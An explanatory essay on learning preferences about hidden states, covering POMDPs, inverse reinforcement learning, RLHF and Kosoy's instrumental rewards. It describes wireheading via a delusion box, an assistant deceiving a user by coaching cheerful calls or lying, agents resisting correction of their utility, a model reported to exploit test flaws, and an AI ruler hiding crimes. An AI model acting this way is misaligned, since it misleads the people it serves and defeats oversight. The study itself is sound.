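# Learning preferences about hidden states of the world and how they unfold over time

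## Hidden states, beliefs and preferences: the basic concepts

Value learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, comparisons or statements, so that an AI system can act on it. This is harder when the person wants something they cannot observe, as people often do. For example, Ana wants her father, who lives in another country, to be well. Her only evidence is a weekly phone call, and his mood on the phone may not match how his week has been. To help her, an assistant has to infer from what she does and says after those calls that she cares about her father's condition, and how much.

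### One phone call

Let W be the father's wellbeing in a given week, with W = 1 for good and W = 0 for poor. Before the call, Ana assigns each a probability of 0.5. The call sounds cheerful with probability 0.9 if W = 1 and 0.3 if W = 0. These numbers are only illustrative.

A *state* is the way things are at one time, here the value of W. An *observation* is what a person or system perceives, here the tone of the call. Several states may be consistent with the same observation. W is a *hidden state* (statisticians say latent variable) because it affects the call but Ana never perceives it. Her *world model* is the set of variables and causal relations she uses to explain and predict what she hears, here wellbeing, tone, and the probabilities that link them. Her *belief* is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given what she has heard.

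Bayes' rule gives the belief. Ana multiplies the prior probability of each state by the chance of the tone she heard in that state, then divides by the total chance of hearing that tone. The products are these:

| | Cheerful call | Gloomy call | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W good | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| W poor | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

P(W = 1 | cheerful) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

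P(W = 1 | gloomy) = 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125

A gloomy call changes Ana's belief more than a cheerful one, because her father rarely sounds gloomy when he is well but quite often puts on a cheerful voice when he isn't. A cheerful call triples the odds that he is well, and a gloomy call divides them by seven. If his wellbeing stayed the same for two weeks and the tone of each call depended only on that, two cheerful calls would bring her to odds of nine to one, a belief of 0.9, but no number of calls would make her certain.

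### Rewards, histories and expected utility

The simplest way to write down what Ana wants is a *reward*, a value for one time step: 1 for a week in which her father is well and 0 for a week in which he is not. A *history*, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states over time. Three weeks that go good, poor, good form the history (1, 0, 1), and the *return* of that history is the sum of its rewards, 2. Often the sum includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the second week's reward by γ, the third week's by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, the same history has a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Discounting may express that Ana cares less about later weeks. It may also express uncertainty about how long the process will last, because the discounted sum equals the expected total reward if the process has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at every step (Kaelbling, Littman and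 Cassandra, 1998, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*). A return is separable over time, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on the state at one time only. A person's utility over histories need not have that form.

Ana has to choose without knowing W, so she weights the utility of each possible state by its probability and adds the results. The sum is her *expected utility*, which is 0.75 after a cheerful call and 0.125 after a gloomy one, although the true utility of the week is either 1 or 0.

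Suppose she can pay for a nurse to visit, which guarantees a good week but costs her the equivalent of 0.4 of a good week. She books the visit after a gloomy call, because it raises her expected utility from 0.125 to 0.6. She doesn't book it after a cheerful call, because it would lower her expected utility from 0.75 to 0.6. Her expected utility is then 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.69 a week. Without a phone, she would do best to book the nurse every week, for 0.6. The call is therefore worth 0.09 a week to her, entirely because it leads her to skip the visit when the call is cheerful. If she could see W, she would send the nurse only when the father was unwell, and her expected utility would be 0.8.

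### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually set problems like this in a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of an agent acting step by step in a changing world. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which some authors simplify to R(s). The name comes from the Markov property, which is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. In an MDP, the agent may be very uncertain about what an action will do, but it always knows the current state.

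That assumption fails for Ana. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, drops it by adding a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to state s′. In Ana's case O contains the 0.9 and the 0.3. The reward still depends on the state and the aim is still the highest expected return. Since the state can change between one observation and the next, updating a belief b takes two steps. The agent first carries the old belief forward through the transition function, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation:

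b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The calculation for Ana's call is the case in which the sum comes to 0.5 for each value of W.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third is the goal and the other three look identical. An agent tries to move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and walls stop the agent at either end. At the start, the agent gives each of the three blank squares a probability of one third. It moves east, does not see the goal, and its belief over the four squares becomes 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and its belief becomes 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. Although it saw a blank square both times, the agent can now be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, because it has kept track of its moves.

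A belief computed in this way contains all the information about the current state in the record of past actions and observations, so the agent can discard the record and act on the belief alone. This holds only for the current state. If Ana also cares how her father was last year, she needs a belief about last year too, and today's news can change it.

In a POMDP, gathering information is also an ordinary action. Ana might ring a neighbour, which takes up her evening and tells her something about W. Kaelbling and colleagues see it as a strength that POMDPs don't put such actions in a separate category because, they argue, nearly everything an agent does both changes the world and yields information.

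### Learning from choices

The nurse example started with a reward and derived the behaviour from it, whereas *inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Suppose an observer sees that Ana books the nurse after gloomy calls and never after cheerful ones. If the observer knows her beliefs, they can infer that a visit costs her more than the 0.25 of a good week she would gain from it after a cheerful call, and less than the 0.875 she gains after a gloomy one. Every cost in that range fits her behaviour equally well. If the observer is mistaken about how she reads her father's voice, the range will be wrong.

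Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called its key difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, since that makes every policy optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a less trivial family in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. For any function h of the state, the best policy stays the same if the reward is increased by γ times the expected h of the next state, minus the h of the present one. Over a long history these additions cancel to leave only −h(s₀), which is fixed by the starting state. If the transition probabilities change, the additions no longer cancel, and two rewards that had favoured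 the same actions may then favour different ones.

People are also inconsistent, so most methods model their choices as probabilistic. The usual formula is the *softmax* rule:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, and σ sets the amount of noise. The person almost always takes the best action when σ is near zero, and chooses almost at random when σ is very large. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields reach this formula by different routes. Machine-learning researchers add a bonus for randomness to the reward, while economists assume that people choose optimally, but partly for temporary reasons that the analyst does not see. Those reasons are also a hidden variable, but the person choosing knows them. W is hidden from Ana herself, so her choices can respond to it only through her belief.

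Copying Ana's behaviour would be simpler than inferring her reward, but as Shah (2018) explains in *What is ambitious value learning?*, a system that imitates people can at best match them, while one that has learned what they care about might do better. In the example, a perfect copy of Ana's policy earns 0.69 a week. An assistant that had learned that she cares about W, and that could read the father's medical reports, might get close to 0.8.

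### Learning from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a person compares two stretches of behaviour and marks the better one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the models fine-tuned with RLHF or its variants.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on Atari games and simulated robots. A policy acts in the environment and produces clips one or two seconds long, while contractors compare pairs of these clips and a neural network fits a reward function to their answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment, and about an hour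 of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which there was no obvious reward function.

The link between reward and answer is a logistic formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry's work on paired comparisons in 1952. If G is the return, the probability that a person prefers history h₁ to history h₂ is

P(h₁ preferred to h₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [G(h₁) − G(h₂)]))

where β says how reliably the person picks the better one. This is the softmax rule for two options, with β in place of 1/σ. Imagine that Ana could see her father's weeks directly and had to compare (1, 1, 0) with (0, 0, 1). The returns are 2 and 1. With β = 1 she prefers the first history 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95% of the time. A learner runs the formula backwards. Given β, a preference rate of 73% implies a difference in return of 1, and enough such differences fix the return of every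 possible history up to one constant, which has no effect on which policy is best. Lang and colleagues, who restate this result from earlier work, add that it presupposes a person who sees the full state.

The formula only roughly models a human judge. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, since people still make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better. They left out discounting, which assumes that the rater doesn't care when in the clip something happens. They also defined the reward over observations and actions, whereas Lang and colleagues define it over states. This choice may not matter much in a video game that shows nearly everything on the screen. In Ana's case, it determines whether the reward is for cheerful phone calls or for her father being well.

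### Four separate questions

It is easy to run several problems together here, and Ana's case helps to pull them apart.

One is whether the objective is about W, the tone of the call, or Ana's belief about W. In most weeks these rise and fall together, but an assistant could improve the tone and the belief while leaving her father as he was. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about hidden variables in a person's world model, and about the true values of those variables rather than the person's estimates of them.

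A person may have a definite preference that their behaviour does not reveal. Wentworth, for example, values the happiness of people he will never meet or affect. His choices could not show how much he values it, because none of them makes any difference to it.

The definition of an objective must also include the times it covers. A reward for the current week doesn't determine whether last year counts, or whether a decline followed by a recovery is as good as the reverse. Shah lets the utility function depend on the whole history and notes that rewards in reinforcement learning typically depend only on states. A planner that adds up rewards from today onwards will ignore last year, since no action can change it, but Ana may still care about what happened then.

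Finally, the variables may not refer to anything. The example assumes that W exists and has two values, but a real person's idea of wellbeing is part of their model of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth imagines someone who values the happiness of ghosts. By observing enough of what this person gives up for the ghosts, a learner could accurately estimate the strength of the preference and still not know how to act on it.

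## Preferences about how things are and about how they appear

An assistant working for Ana could aim for a cheerful phone call, for her to believe that her father is well, or for him to actually be well. Defining these aims exactly makes it possible to calculate when they lead to different actions.

### Three objectives

Let o be the tone of the call and W the father's wellbeing, as before. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1:

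- **Utility of observations:** 1 if the call is cheerful and 0 if it is gloomy.
- **Utility of the person's belief:** the probability Ana gives to W = 1 after the call. This is her estimated utility.
- **Utility of the state:** W itself, which is the true utility.

The assistant ranks each action a by the expected value of its objective:

Observations: P(cheerful | a)

Belief: Σₒ P(o | a) × P_Ana(W = 1 | o)

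State: P(W = 1 | a)

P stands for the assistant's probabilities and P_Ana for the ones Ana uses to interpret the call. The assistant can't see W either, so it has to rely on its own beliefs whichever objective it has. But it is trying to raise somebody's belief only when it has the belief objective.

Suppose that before the next call, the assistant can either arrange a care visit or coach the father to sound cheerful. The visit raises the chance of a good week from 0.5 to 0.8 (the nurse in the earlier example guaranteed a good week). The coaching leaves the chance at 0.5 but makes every call cheerful. Ana suspects nothing, so she still believes W = 1 with probability 0.75 after a cheerful call and 0.125 after a gloomy one.

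After a care visit, the call is cheerful with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Ana's estimate then averages 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.6125. After coaching, her estimate is always 0.75.

| | Chance of a cheerful call | Ana's average estimate, unsuspecting | Ana's average estimate, informed | Chance her father is well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Care visit | 0.78 | 0.6125 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
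| Coaching | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The care visit has a higher true utility than coaching, 0.8 compared with 0.5. But coaching ranks higher when judged by the tone of the call or by an unsuspecting Ana's estimate.

If Ana knew what the assistant had done, her average estimate would equal the true probability. She would learn nothing from a coached father's cheerful call, and her estimate would stay at 0.5. The belief objective therefore goes wrong only when she is misinformed, but it can also give the assistant a reason to misinform her. If the assistant arranged a care visit and told her about it, her average estimate would rise to 0.8, higher than under secret coaching. If it instead coached her father and falsely told her it had arranged a care visit, her average estimate would be higher still, because she would hear a cheerful call every week and believe he was well with probability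 0.72 / 0.78, or about 0.92.

Coaching also makes Ana's own decisions worse. When her father's calls are honest, she books the nurse after the gloomy ones, and her expected utility is 0.69 a week. When he is coached, she never hears a gloomy call, so she never books the nurse. Her expected utility falls to 0.5, though she estimates it at 0.75.

### The delusion box

Ana's assistant deceives someone else, but *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what an agent would do if it could deceive itself. The agents in the paper are variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a general learning agent, and each has a utility function over its history of interaction with the environment.

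Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment, which produces observations, and a *delusion box*, which those observations pass through before reaching the agent. The box applies a function d that turns one observation into another. At first d leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it. Every action consists of a new program for the box and an ordinary action in the inner environment. Coaching works like a box that turns both tones of voice into a cheerful one, except that the assistant programs it and Ana receives the output.

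They considered four agents. A reinforcement-learning agent, whose observations include a reward, will set the box to show the maximum reward. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is a certain sequence of observations, will have the box produce that sequence if this is quicker than achieving it in the inner environment. A prediction-seeking agent, which gains utility from each correct prediction, will have the box show something easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which gains utility by ruling out possible environments, has a reason to leave the box alone most of the time, because it learns little from observations that it wrote itself.

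Let P(DB) be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent does not use it. The maximum reward is 1.

Value of using the box: at least P(DB) × 1

Value of not using it: at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1

The second line generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box. Even so, using the box is better once P(DB) exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). An assistant that earned a reward of 1 for every cheerful call and could expect 0.78 from care visits would use the box by the time it was 82% sure that there was one.

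Ring and Orseau describe these results as statements supported by arguments, and don't claim to have proved all of them. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident enough that the box exists. Researchers usually call the behaviour *wireheading*, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains.

The agents lose touch with the world to different degrees. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their observations. Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program. Under simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because it already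 receives the maximum reward and only a change to its program could lower that reward.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol recently exploited flaws in some of its tests, so its score differed from what it achieved. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the length of software task the model completes half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if evaluators discard the cheating attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.

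### Utility computed on a learned model

The agents that use the box have utility functions defined on what they observe. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead. He begins with the example of his dogs, which are out of his sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares whether they are happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model inferred from his observations, and he would avoid anything that made the model less accurate.

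An agent of this kind works in two steps. It infers a model q of its environment from the record h of its past actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states in that model:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of hidden states. When utility depends on one yes-or-no variable, this is the calculation that gave Ana 0.75. The record has to include actions as well as observations, so that the agent can take account of its own tampering. An agent that knows it has set the box to "cheerful" learns nothing from a cheerful observation, and is in the position of the informed Ana in the table.

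Hibbard illustrates the proposal with an environment of three Boolean variables, s, r and v, which change at every time step:

s(t) = r(t−1) xor v(t−1), flipped with probability 0.01

r(t) = s(t−1)

v(t) = r(t−1)

The *xor* of two variables is true when exactly one of them is true. The agent has two displays, which normally show s and v. It also has a delusion box, a switch that makes the displays show whatever the agent chooses. Nothing ever displays r. At each step the agent guesses the value of r, and its utility is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

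The agent starts with a training period in which it only learns how the environment works. With the switch off, the displays usually repeat a cycle of seven patterns. Two Boolean variables have only four combinations, so they can't generate a cycle of seven by themselves. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so some hidden state must have kept advancing in the meantime. The shortest model that fits has three variables. Hibbard wrote a program to check 1,458 simple candidates, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

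The designer had to write the utility function before the agent had this model, so the function could not refer to r by name. Hibbard instead defines it using a description, "the environment variable that is not observed". Once the agent has learned a model, it matches the description to a variable in it, in this case r, the only one that fits.

The agent's expected utility at each step is the probability that it guesses r correctly. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calculates that it will guess correctly 99% of the time with the switch off and 50% of the time with it on. In fact, the rules allow it to be right every time with the switch off, because r copies the previous step's value of s, which the agent has just seen. Either way, the agent does best to leave the switch off, because a false display would not change r and would make it harder to guess.

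The example favours the proposal in one respect, because its utility function rewards correct guesses and so always gives the agent a use for accurate observations. An agent that simply wants W = 1 has a use for them only if they help it choose what to do. Ana's phone call was worth 0.09 a week to her because it told her when she could do without the nurse. If there had been no nurse to book, an honest call would have done nothing for her father's wellbeing. Hibbard makes the related point that an agent no longer needs to observe a deterministic environment once it has learned an accurate model of it. Defining utility on the state removes the reward for self-deception, but the agent will keep seeking the truth only if the truth is useful to it.

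Hibbard also acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. He notes that the description in the utility function might match no variable in the learned model, or several. In his example it matches exactly one, but to follow an instruction such as keeping a named person healthy, the agent would have to recognise both the person and their health in a model it had built itself.

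The most serious weakness he concedes is that errors in the model become errors in the utility. Suppose Ana's assistant wrongly believes that practising a cheerful voice raises the father's chance of a good week to 0.85. It will still choose coaching over care, even though its objective is the state itself. Hibbard first replied to this problem in a short note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), arguing that an agent with a bad model has more pressing problems. His example is that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

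This shows that every agent needs a good model, but one of the two mistakes is easier to discover. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer makes a false prediction and finds out as soon as they use it. An assistant that has matched "wellbeing" to the wrong variable may predict every phone call correctly and never see evidence of the mistake.

An agent may also resist corrections to its utility function as its model improves. In 2012 Hibbard proved that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function, provided that it modifies itself only for a strict gain and that nothing in the environment can read or alter its program. This protects a good utility function from corruption but can also prevent a bad one from being corrected. In the later book he accepts that an agent might calculate that future updates would lower its utility, as measured by its current function, and act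 to remove those updates. For example, an assistant that had confused wellbeing with tone of voice might resist correction because it would expect fewer cheerful calls afterwards.

### Reward as evidence about utility

In Hibbard's approach, the designers have to specify what the agent should value. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the agent to learn this from rewards, as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent does, but without having a reason to tamper with them. They treat the reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function, which the agent tries to maximise.

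In their model, a person with the true utility function u\* sees the state s and gives an *inner reward* equal to u\*(s). The agent receives only an *observed reward*, which equals the inner reward unless the agent has tampered with its sensor. The agent starts with a probability C(u) for each possible utility function u and updates these probabilities using the observed reward.

This is not enough to prevent wireheading, as their chess example shows. The agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one, and is considering two utility functions:

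| | Prior probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (losing is bad) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ (losing is good) | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to show a reward of 1, it becomes certain of u₂, because only u₂ gives a lost position a value of 1. It then expects a utility of 1, while a neutral position would give it 0, so it prefers to lose, having arranged to receive evidence that its user wants it to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that learns in this way, with no further restriction, values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would.

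Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if its two predictions of the reward agree in every state the action could lead to. The first prediction is its forecast of what its sensor will show. The second, which it derives from C(u), is its belief about how valuable the state really is. With the sensor fixed at 1, the agent forecasts a reward of 1 with certainty, but it gives a lost position only a one-third chance of really being worth 1, so the action is not allowed.

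The agent's expected utility for the remaining actions depends only on the states it expects to reach and its prior over utility functions. A lost position is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the neutral position's 0, so the agent no longer prefers to lose.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. The restriction only rules out expecting, before acting, that its beliefs about what is valuable will shift in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change one's opinion about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Tampering with the sensor is like deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

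They also tested the idea in a toy environment with ten possible utility functions and 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four reward-sensor settings. The ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose the sensor setting that showed the maximum reward. Under most parameter settings, the restricted agent could choose only states in which the sensor worked properly.

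These results cover an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. They also require the two predictions to agree whenever the sensor is working, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how designers could ensure this in general. The restriction also doesn't stop another person from tampering with the sensor.

Everitt and Hutter also qualify Hibbard's proposal. A sensor is part of the world, so a utility function defined on states can still reward tampering, for example by valuing the number the sensor shows. To rule this out, the utility function must depend only on the *inner state*, which is everything except the setting of the sensor. In Ana's case, the tone of the call is also part of the state of the world, so an objective about that state excludes coaching only if it specifies the father's wellbeing. The agent can't learn from rewards alone which of these functions is right, because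 a function that values whatever the sensor shows will always agree with the sensor.

### Can a difference that nobody perceives matter?

So far the argument has assumed that Ana can reasonably want W = 1 and not merely want to believe it. Some people deny this. Compare a week in which her father sounds cheerful because he is well with one in which he sounds just as cheerful because of coaching, and suppose that she never finds out. The objection runs as follows:

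1. Ana's experiences are the same in both cases, now and in the future.
2. Her utility can differ between two cases only if she can perceive some difference between them.
3. Her utility is therefore the same in both.
4. An assistant acting for Ana has a reason to prefer one case only if her utility is higher in it.
5. The assistant therefore has no reason, on her behalf, to prefer the case in which her father is well.

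No single meaning of "utility" makes both of the argument's premises true. If utility means happiness, it is plausible that Ana's utility differs only when she can perceive a difference, but it is false that the assistant should consider only her utility, unless her own happiness is all she cares about. If utility means whatever represents a person's preferences, the assistant should go by Ana's utility, but it can differ between cases that she can't tell apart.

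Commenters on the forum LessWrong argued over this under KatjaGrace's post *Normative reductionism* (2019). Dagon held that "Without some perceptible difference, your utility cannot be different." gjm replied that his utility function assigns values to states of the world, not to states of his experience. He added that a second function leads from his experiences to his beliefs, and from those to an estimate of his utility. The two functions correspond to the true and estimated utility in Ana's example. gjm said he has to act on the estimate, but if someone proposed to change the world and his experience in ways that didn't match, his preferences would depend on the change to the world.

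He supported this with choices about harms after his own death. If a killer were going to shoot him either way, he would prefer that the killer not go on to murder a million others, although he would be dead and unable to perceive the difference. He would also accept a slap in the face beforehand to save the million. To address the objection that he might accept the slap for peace of mind in his last moments, gjm imagined another offer, in which the million die whatever he does and accepting the slap gets him only a false but convincing assurance that they won't. He would refuse this offer, whereas he should accept both if his motive were peace of mind.

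The same test would work for Ana. Someone could ask her in advance how much she would pay for each of two options: a care visit, or coaching that she would then forget about. When she chooses, she knows what each option does, even if she could not tell them apart afterwards.

Dagon disagreed, calling preferences between indistinguishable worlds incoherent. He later described preferences about things with no perceptible existence as harmless but silly, comparing them to a preference for invisible pink unicorns. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that an agent can pursue something even if it will never receive evidence of success. Calling a preference silly criticizes what someone wants, but doesn't show that they don't want it. The unicorn comparison also raises the separate problem of variables with no counterpart in reality, which a later section discusses. Ana's case doesn't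 have that problem, because her father exists and is either well or not.

Ana can't perceive the difference between care and coaching, but the father can. A weaker version of the objection says that a difference matters only if somebody perceives it. Care is still better than coaching on that version, because the father experiences his own bad week. Even a person who thinks that only experiences matter will want an assistant to pursue a hidden state if they care about experiences other than their own. The example of the million murders counts against the claim that a difference affects a person's utility only if that person can perceive it. It doesn't count against the weaker claim, because the victims would perceive the difference. Testing the weaker claim requires a case that nobody perceives, such as a broken promise to a dead man that no living person remembers.

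The best-known test is the *experience machine*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked, and once inside they would not know that the experiences weren't real. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the thought experiment is aimed at *mental statism*, the view that only a person's mental states determine how well their life goes. Nozick thought that people value being kind or generous and not just the experience of it, and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide" (quoted in the New Statesman, 2025). Everitt and Hutter draw a parallel with their own agents, noting that one that maximises reward would enter the machine and one that maximises a utility function over states would not.

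Refusing to enter the machine is weaker evidence for preferences about reality than it may seem. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* lists several factors that critics believe distort people's answers. People may doubt that the machine would work as promised, or be horrified by the way Nozick describes it. They may also have a *status quo bias*, an undue preference for the life they already have. Someone who discovered that they had always lived in the machine might not want to leave it, and that reluctance would have little to do with reality. A system that learned from a refusal alone could easily mistake any of these factors for a desire to stay in contact with the real world.

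Another factor is that people find it hard to give up responsibility for those they love. Critics count this as a distortion because the thought experiment is supposed to concern only what is good for the person who enters. For value learning, it is evidence of a preference about how things are. If Ana turned down a machine that would supply a cheerful simulated call every week, because her real father would still need her, she would show that she cares about W.

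The objection also has an unwelcome consequence for powerful AI systems. A commenter called Gurkenglas suggested that an AI ruler that valued only what its citizens could detect might hide its past crimes, since they could lower nobody's utility once all the evidence was gone. Dagon agreed that crimes nobody could detect would not lower anyone's utility. Charlie Steiner replied that he would prefer not to be lied to, even if the liar was sure he would never find out.

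People also care about their own experiences. For gjm, being made to believe falsely that his family had been murdered would be very bad, though not as bad as the murders themselves. Ana may likewise want both her father's wellbeing and her own peace of mind. Suppose her utility is W plus λ times her belief that W = 1, where λ is the weight she gives to reassurance. If she suspects nothing, a care visit is worth 0.8 + 0.6125λ and coaching is worth 0.5 + 0.75λ. Coaching is worth more only if λ is greater than about 2.2, meaning she cares more than twice as much about believing that her father is well as about his being well.

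## Which objectives over hidden states can be learned

An assistant whose objective is W itself has no reason to coach anyone to sound cheerful. But it can't perceive W any better than Ana can, so it has to learn to raise a quantity it never observes. Whether it can learn this depends on what evidence its actions could produce.

### A reward that no experiment can reveal

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives a small example in which learning is impossible. An agent starts in a state worth 1/2. From then on it is always in either a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth 0. It has two actions and knows what each state is worth, but it is considering two hypotheses about what the actions do:

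| | Action a₊ leads to | Action a₋ leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis T₊ | good state (1) | bad state (0) |
| Hypothesis T₋ | bad state (0) | good state (1) |

The agent receives the same blank observation whatever happens. It should always choose a₊ if T₊ is true and a₋ if T₋ is true, but it can never learn which is true. It can move to the good state at any step, so its mistakes are reversible and its only obstacle is a lack of evidence. Ana would be in this position if she could send her father either of two medicines, knew that one helps and the other harms but not which, and would never hear from him again.

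The usual measure of learning is *regret*, the expected return of a reference agent that knew the true environment from the start minus the learner's expected return. An agent is learning if its average regret per step falls towards zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which gives the distant future more weight. In the example with γ = 0.9, the reference agent's return is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5. A learner that assigns the two hypotheses equal probability has an expected return of 5, whatever it does. Its regret is 4.5. Multiplying by 1 − γ gives an average of 0.45 per step, which rises towards 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

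One possible repair is to replace the hidden reward with a reward that the agent can compute, namely the expected value of the hidden one given the history h of its actions and observations:

ER(h) = E[R(s) | h]

Every policy has the same expected return under ER as under R, because averaging the expectations over all histories gives the original average. An agent that only wants the best policy according to its prior therefore loses nothing by using ER, but its regret may change. In the example, ER is always 1/2, so the learner and the reference agent both earn 5 and the regret is zero. Kosoy explains that after the substitution, the reference agent knows how the observations behave but must compute its reward as if it did not know which hypothesis was true. The learner appears to be doing as well as possible, although it is still as likely to be in the bad state as in the good one. She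 adds that ER is more complicated than R, which could make a general-purpose learning algorithm much slower.

### States that an experiment can tell apart

The example is unlearnable because the good and bad states differ in value but not in anything the agent could observe. Kosoy gives the case of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a malaria charity. She will probably never see the person she saves, but people can check whether that person survives. If she cared instead about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose condition had no effect on the rest of the world, nobody could check its condition. Whether a person can care about such differences is a separate question from whether an agent can learn to act on them.

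Kosoy solves this by attaching rewards to *instrumental states*, which specify the probability of each observation after any sequence of actions. The definition is recursive. With no steps left, there is only one instrumental state. With n + 1 steps left, an instrumental state gives, for each action, the probability of each observation and the n-step instrumental state that follows it. The full definition takes the limit as n grows. Two states in a model that would always produce the same observations are the same instrumental state, so the good and bad states in her example merge into one.

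An *instrumental reward function* is a continuous function R of the instrumental state that is also affine, meaning that for any two instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p,

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1 − p) R(ν)

The mixture on the left behaves like μ with probability p and like ν otherwise. No experiment could distinguish it from a lottery between the two, and in expected-utility theory the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.

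This condition rules out some rewards that sound ordinary. Suppose Ana can either phone her father this week or ask a neighbour to call on him, but not both, and each would bring either good or bad news. Her reward is 1 if the two reports would have agreed and 0 otherwise. In a fifty-fifty lottery between "both good" and "both bad", she gets good news half the time whichever she chooses. The same is true of a fifty-fifty lottery between "only the phone call good" and "only the neighbour's report good". If nothing later reveals the report she didn't ask for, the two lotteries are the same instrumental state, so an affine reward must give them the same value. But this reward gives the first lottery a value of 1, because the reports always agree, and the second a value of 0, because they never do.

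### Matching rewards with experiments

Kosoy also defines rewards by way of experiments. An experiment consists of a policy π that is certain to stop eventually in every environment, and a bounded score r(h) for the history h recorded by the time it stops. The reward of an instrumental state μ is then the expected score of an experiment that starts there:

R(μ) = E[r(h)], where h comes from following π in μ

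Her first theorem is that the two definitions are equivalent. Every experiment of this kind defines an instrumental reward function, and every instrumental reward function with values between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. A single run therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the reward, though it may be a poor one.

Ana's phone call can serve as such an experiment. Recall that the call is cheerful with probability 0.9 if her father is well and 0.3 if he isn't. Score a cheerful call as 7/6 and a gloomy one as −1/2. The expected score is then equal to W:

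If W = 1: 0.9 × 7/6 − 0.1 × 1/2 = 1

If W = 0: 0.3 × 7/6 − 0.7 × 1/2 = 0

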